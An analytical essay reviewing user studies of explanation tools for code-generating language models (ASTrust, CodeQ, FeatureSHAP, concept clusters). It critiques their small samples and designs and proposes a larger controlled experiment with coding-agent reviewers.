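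Liking an explanation, finding a bug and understanding the model don't guarantee one another. A developer can like a clear visualization and still miss the bug, or find the bug by running the function on a test input and learn nothing about the model. Most existing studies asked people for their opinions, so they mainly measure whether people like the explanations.

### What people said they found useful

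Palacio and colleagues tested ASTrust's local explanations in a survey. They invited 50 people with experience in machine learning and software engineering, and kept 24 of the 27 responses. Each person answered one of four versions of the survey, all based on four Python methods that the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo had completed. The first group saw only the code. The second also saw the tokens in a row with their probabilities. The other two groups saw ASTrust's syntax tree, one for the generated part alone and the other for the whole snippet.

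The group sizes can be worked out from the reported percentages. Values such as 14%, 29% and 57% are sevenths, and 17%, 33% and 67% are sixths, so seven people saw the token display, seven saw the partial tree and six saw the complete tree. The remaining four saw no explanation. The table converts the percentages into numbers of people.

| Answer | Tokens in a row (7 people) | Partial tree (7) | Complete tree (6) |
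|---|---|---|---|
| The visualisation was useful for explaining the model's behaviour | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| It was unnecessarily complex | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| It was easy to read and use | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| The model is highly reliable | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| The model is not reliable | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Impossible to tell | 2 | 3 | 2 |

Participants also rated how useful the information was for each of the four samples. They rated the token display useful or slightly useful in 75% of answers, and Palacio and colleagues report a combined 67.48% for the two trees. Their combined figures can't be quite right. They report that 43.57% of answers about the trees were "useful", but the separate figures are 39.29% and 41.66%, and a weighted average can't be higher than both. Pooling the answers directly gives 65% for useful or slightly useful, which is still below the token display.

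Palacio and colleagues conclude that "AST visualizations were viewed most favorably among explanation types" and later that participants preferred trees to token sequences, but the token display did slightly better on both questions about usefulness. The partial tree did better on readability, with four of seven people against two of seven, but the complete tree did worst. In groups this small, one person's answer can shift a result by 14 percentage points or more, so the survey doesn't establish a preference for either trees or tokens.

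The comments help explain the mixed ratings. People liked the colours and the score beside each token but disliked seeing scores for spaces and punctuation. Some who saw the partial tree thought it left out important details, while some who saw the complete tree found it overloaded. Several wanted to collapse branches they didn't need.

To evaluate CodeQ, Khati and colleagues contacted 86 people and surveyed 37 of them (15 researchers and 22 students). Participants saw five Python completions and five Java tests, along with CodeQ diagrams showing which categories of input had influenced the output. Most found the diagrams informative (78% for Python and 79% for Java), but fewer found them easy to read (52% and 59%).

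Among the participants, 89% agreed that CodeQ could help with fine-tuning a code model and 84% that it could help interpret a model's output. Support was lowest for debugging a model, where 56% agreed and 22% disagreed. Most of these are tasks for people who build models. Interpreting the output is the only one a developer might do when deciding whether to merge ten lines of Python.

Several participants said that high-level categories were helpful and that token-level methods are too fine-grained. These comments support the expectation about familiar concepts, but Khati and colleagues acknowledge that the survey had no token-level display for comparison.

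FeatureSHAP also received good ratings, with a median of 4 out of 5 for usefulness in both code generation and code summarization. Vitale and colleagues recruited 37 people from their academic network, including 26 PhD or master's students and seven people who worked in industry. Each person saw three generated programs and three code summaries, with the influential parts of the input highlighted and labelled with percentages. They rated whether the highlighting helped them understand the output and check that it matched the input, and whether it would help them accept, change or reject the output.

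Vitale and colleagues conclude that FeatureSHAP helps practitioners make more informed decisions. But they asked participants whether the highlighting *would* assist them, and didn't have them make decisions that could be right or wrong. All participants saw only FeatureSHAP's version of the highlighting, so we can't tell from the ratings whether highlighting whole requirements is better than highlighting tokens or showing the prompt and code without highlighting.

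One participant said the highlighting could make decisions worse, because they might "mistakenly accept generated code" that handles the highlighted parts well and ignores the rest. A reviewer could also easily assume that the code fulfils a highlighted requirement, when FeatureSHAP measures only how strongly the requirement influenced the code. Suppose the prompt for `countCharts` includes a requirement to ignore case, and the model generates `letter.lower() == character`. The requirement clearly influenced the code and could receive a high score, but a search for "B" in "Banana" would return 0 because the function converts only one side of the comparison.

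Another participant said they would write a better prompt after seeing from the highlighting that the model had put more weight on the initialisation than on the regular expression. This benefit is plausible, and a study could measure it by checking whether the program generated from the revised prompt passes more tests than the one generated from the original.

### Distrust when every sample is wrong

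The ASTrust survey's question about the model's reliability comes closest to measuring judgement. Two of the seven people who saw the token display called the model highly reliable, while none of the 13 who saw a tree did. All four samples contained an error, so Palacio and colleagues consider an explanation more valuable when more people decide not to rely on the model. They therefore take the result as evidence that trees are the most effective display for judging reliability.

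Two people are not much evidence. If the display made no difference and two of these 20 participants were going to trust the model anyway, both would land in the token group by chance in about 11% of random assignments:

$$\frac{7}{20}\times\frac{6}{19} = 0.11$$

The published results also omit answers to this question from the four people who saw no explanation. The trees may have made people more cautious than the token display did, but it's unclear whether they made anyone more cautious than seeing the code alone would have.

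The criterion would be flawed even with a larger sample, because when all the code is wrong, a display that only makes people suspicious gets a perfect score. A red banner reading "do not trust this code" would score as well as the best possible explanation. To distinguish useful caution from general suspicion, a study must also include correct code and count how often people reject it.

The share of wrong samples also affects how useful a warning appears. In a hypothetical example, a display leads reviewers to reject 80% of wrong programs but also 40% of correct ones. If 80 of 100 programs are wrong, reviewers reject 64 wrong programs and 8 correct ones, so 89% of the rejections are justified. If only 10 are wrong, they reject 8 wrong programs and 36 correct ones, so only 18% are justified. Eight of the ten samples in CodeQ's survey were wrong, as in the first case, but a developer using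 a good model may be closer to the second.

Palacio and colleagues also asked participants to explain the errors in their own words, and the answers show that people read the scores. Those who saw only the code often blamed the training data. One suggested that the model hadn't seen enough examples to distinguish `=` from `==`. Those who saw scores tended to cite them instead, for example that `=` had a probability of 0.0096. The scores changed how people explained an error, which is perhaps a step towards understanding the model. But the people without an explanation had evidently noticed errors too, and the paper doesn't report how many in each group found the right one, which would have been closer to a test of judgement than any of the ratings.

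People can misread a low probability as a sign that a prediction is wrong. One participant wrote that the probabilities were very low, "so the predictions are not correct". A low probability can just mean that the model had several good options, and Spiess and colleagues found only a weak link between GPT-3.5's average token probabilities and whether its code passed tests.

### When people and models choose different tokens

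Before showing participants CodeQ's explanations, Khati and colleagues also asked them to mark the tokens they thought were responsible for an output. They compared these choices with CodeQ's rationales using Jaccard similarity, the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either.

If CodeQ's rationale for `character` is `character` and `==`, and a programmer marks `character`, `string`, `for` and `count`, the two sets share one of five distinct tokens, so their similarity is 0.2. The average similarity in the survey was 0.074 for code completion and 0.306 for test generation. The code completion average is close to the similarity of two seven-token sets with one token in common (1/13, or 0.077).

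A rationale is supposed to report what the model used, which may differ from what people use, so a score of 0.074 does not necessarily mean that CodeQ failed. If the model just repeats the last name in the parameter list, for example, an accurate rationale would contain that name and perhaps the closing parenthesis, while a programmer would point to the purpose of the function. The overlap would be small, but the programmer needs to know that the model is only repeating a name, and an explanation that always matched human choices would hide this.

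A mismatch was especially likely because eight of the ten sampled outputs were wrong. A programmer asked which tokens led to `letter == string` has to guess how the model made the mistake, because no sensible reasoning leads to that code. Comparing the overlap for correct and incorrect outputs would help, but the survey's two correct samples are too few to show much.

Khati and colleagues favour the first interpretation, that the model differs from people, and describe the gap as a "meaningful divergence from expert reasoning". They connect this divergence with their finding that the model relies on shallow syntax. The low scores fit this interpretation, but the greedy search could also have produced them by returning the wrong tokens.

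The figures are even harder to interpret because two comparisons are missing, the overlap between participants and the overlap expected by chance. A score of 0.074 for the model is much less striking if two programmers' selections have a similarity of only 0.15 than if they have a similarity of 0.8. If a context has 80 tokens and the model and the programmer each pick seven at random, their average similarity is about 0.05, not far below the result for code completion. The survey's contexts and token sets may have had other sizes, so this example shows only that a small positive score doesn't necessarily indicate partial agreement.

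After marking their own tokens, the participants saw CodeQ's rationales and said whether they agreed with them. For code completion, 53.6% agreed, although the rationales had almost nothing in common with their own choices. For test generation, 62% agreed. Some participants may have recognised a cause they had overlooked, while others may just have found the explanation reasonable when they saw it. Either way, people agree with a rationale they are shown much more readily than they choose the same tokens themselves, so surveys that measure only agreement will make explanations look better.

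Participants also judged whether each output was correct before they saw any explanation. Asking them again afterwards would have shown whether CodeQ changed their judgments, and in which direction, but the published results don't include this comparison.

An eye-tracking study approached the difference between people and models from another side. Jiliang Li, Yifan Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Do Machines and Humans Focus on Similar Code?*, measured how often and how long programmers looked at parts of a program while summarising it. They compared this with SHAP scores for the tokens that influenced language models' summaries of code, and found no statistically significant relationship. (This is a different group from the Li and colleagues who studied tokenizers.)

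The comparison is rough because looking at a token is different from being influenced by it. A programmer may stare at a confusing line and then leave it out of the summary. But the study also found that closer agreement between the models' focus and the programmers' did not seem to be associated with better summaries. This is a good reason not to treat resemblance to people as a goal, at least when focus is measured this way.

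### Whether a named concept adds understanding

Of these studies, Sharma and colleagues' work on latent concepts compares tokens and concepts most directly. They report that adding concepts improved explanations by 37 percentage points over token attributions for a model that identifies a snippet's programming language. Three researchers with experience in programming languages saw each snippet, the model's prediction and the single most influential token, such as `<`. They also saw a word cloud of the tokens in the same cluster, and a language model's description of the cluster and of whether it helped explain the prediction.

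They answered two yes-or-no questions. They said that the token alone indicated the language in 24.3% of cases, and that the cluster information helped in 48.6%. In 37% of cases, the token was not enough but the cluster helped. Adding these to the 24.3% where the token was enough gives 61.3% of cases with a satisfactory explanation and leaves 38.7% with none.

Concept-level explanations could help developers judge code, since a cluster can show that a `<` opens a PHP block. The three researchers also agreed moderately well, with kappa values of 0.577 and 0.525, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

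However, the study could hardly have produced a negative result. The researchers saw the concept information in addition to the token, so the gain includes every case where the extra material seemed to help but cannot include cases where it misled. The study also did not show them a random cluster with an equally fluent description, which would have separated the effect of the concept from that of having a few more sentences to read. The language model's opinion on whether the cluster was helpful may have influenced their answers too.

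The gain is in how well a prediction seems explained, which is only weak evidence that the explanations help developers judge code. Anyone with experience in programming languages can usually tell PHP from Java from the snippet alone, so the researchers could check the prediction without an explanation. The gain doesn't show whether knowing the cluster would help them find a fault in a program. Sharma and colleagues also tried the method on detecting compilation errors, which is closer to a developer's concerns, but found the attributions unstable.

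### What happens when people have to produce working code

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) measured performance directly in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*. They gave 30 programmers coding tasks with completions from a language model and compared three displays: no highlights, highlights on the tokens the model had given the lowest probabilities, and highlights on the tokens a programmer was most likely to edit, according to a separate prediction.

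Highlighting improbable tokens gave no benefit over showing the completion without highlights. Highlighting the tokens that people were likely to edit gave participants useful information about where changes were needed. They worked faster, made more targeted changes, and preferred this display.

This result weakens the case for the simplest use of ASTrust. Its trees combine the same kind of token probabilities that didn't help here, and combining them can't add missing information about errors. A tree could still make the existing information easier to use, for instance by highlighting one doubtful condition instead of six scattered fragments. Vasconcelos and colleagues highlighted tokens rather than syntactic constructs, so their study doesn't rule this out.

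The more successful display predicted what programmers would edit, which helps a reviewer decide where to look first but doesn't explain why the model wrote the code. If the aim is to help people judge code, explanations of the model have to be compared with aids like this one and with ordinary tests.

### From short snippets to coding agents

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can read a project's files, edit several of them, run commands and react to the results. The developer typically sees a finished set of changes instead of a single completion. None of the surveys on ASTrust, CodeQ and FeatureSHAP tested explanations in this setting, and some of their results apply to it better than others.

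The readability problem probably gets worse with larger code changes. The largest sample in the ASTrust survey had 139 tokens and a tree with 117 nodes, and four of the six people who saw complete trees found them unnecessarily complex. At the same ratio, a change of 5,000 tokens would produce a tree with about 4,200 nodes. Collapsing branches would help, but the tool would have to choose which ones to show, and a median score can hide a single important token.

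The evidence about trust applies poorly to stronger models and agents. The errors in the ASTrust survey included missing colons, wrong indentation and undefined variables, which a parser or a test run would catch before review. Stronger models make fewer such mistakes, and an agent can repair many of them itself. Reviewers are more often left with a misunderstood requirement or a side effect in another part of the project. For example, an agent might add a parameter to `countCharts` and update its tests, but not update a second file that calls the function. Every token the agent wrote may have had a high probability, but the fault is in a line it didn't change, so a display that scores generated tokens would not show it.

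The concepts also need to be broader. A reviewer of a large change wants to know whether the change covers each requirement, why the agent edited a particular file, and whether the agent weakened a test. Concepts such as "loop" and "parameter" are too narrow to answer these questions. The requirements in a prompt, which FeatureSHAP uses as its units, are a better fit, as are the methods and classes that CodeQ used for Java tests. Participants found the methods and classes about as informative as syntax categories, though again nobody compared the two on the same task.

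The methods would be difficult to run, however. FeatureSHAP used about seven altered prompts for each generated program, so explaining a 20-minute agent task would take another two hours and 20 minutes. An agent may also work through the project differently when given the same prompt twice, so some of a requirement's apparent influence would be ordinary variation between runs, which would take still more runs to measure. CodeQ's search would begin by trying every earlier token separately. With 50,000 tokens of project files and command output in the context, the first step of explaining one token would take 50,000 model calls.

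An agent can instead describe its plan and reasons in ordinary language, with little extra work. If familiar concepts are what make an explanation helpful, this kind should help the most. But in the CodeQ survey, people often agreed with rationales they would not have chosen themselves. They might agree even more readily with a fluent account of a change, including when the change is wrong. This concern extrapolates from a survey about token diagrams and needs to be tested with real changes.

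### An experiment that would settle the question

A better experiment would ask professional developers to review changes that a current coding agent made to real projects. The researchers would use hidden tests and careful inspection by people outside the study to establish which changes are correct. Some would be correct, and others would ignore a requirement, contain faulty logic or break another file. The share of incorrect changes should be close to the agent's error rate in normal use, and there should be enough of them to measure how often reviewers catch them.

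Before the experiment starts, the researchers should check that the scores they plan to display are related to this agent's errors. If the scores are uninformative, they can't help reviewers however they are displayed, so the researchers couldn't learn anything about concepts from a disappointing result. They would then randomly assign reviewers to one of four displays, with the same time limit for everyone.

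| Display | What it adds to the experiment |
|---|---|
| The change and its visible test results | Shows how well developers judge code without an explanation |
| The same, with scores on tokens or lines | Tests whether the scores help at all |
| The same scores, grouped by requirement, function or file | Tests whether familiar concepts help, by comparison with the second display |
| The grouped display with scores from an unrelated change | Shows how much of the effect comes from the format alone |

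The reviewers would accept or reject each change and mark where they think the fault is, which measures their judgement. To measure understanding, they would predict how the agent's output would change if someone removed a requirement, and the researchers would then remove it and run the agent. The reviewers would rate usefulness last, to keep the three outcomes separate.

The experiment has to be much larger than the existing surveys. Suppose developers make the right decision 60% of the time with token scores, and the researchers want to detect an increase to 70% with grouped scores. With the usual settings (a 5% risk of a false positive and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the number of independent decisions for each display is

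$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.3)}{(0.7 - 0.6)^2} \approx 353$$

Decisions by the same person aren't independent, since some people are better reviewers. If each person reviews 12 changes and the correlation between their decisions is 0.1, the required number of decisions rises by a factor of 1 + 11 × 0.1, or 2.1. Each display then needs about 741 decisions, or 62 reviewers, for a total of 248 reviewers. A design in which everyone uses all four displays on different changes would need fewer people.

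The claim about familiar concepts would hold if reviewers with the grouped scores caught more wrong changes than reviewers with token scores did, and rejected no more correct ones. If they rejected more of both, the display would have made them more suspicious of changes in general. If scores from an unrelated change helped just as much as the real ones, the benefit would come from dividing a large change into familiar pieces, which a tool could do without explaining the model.
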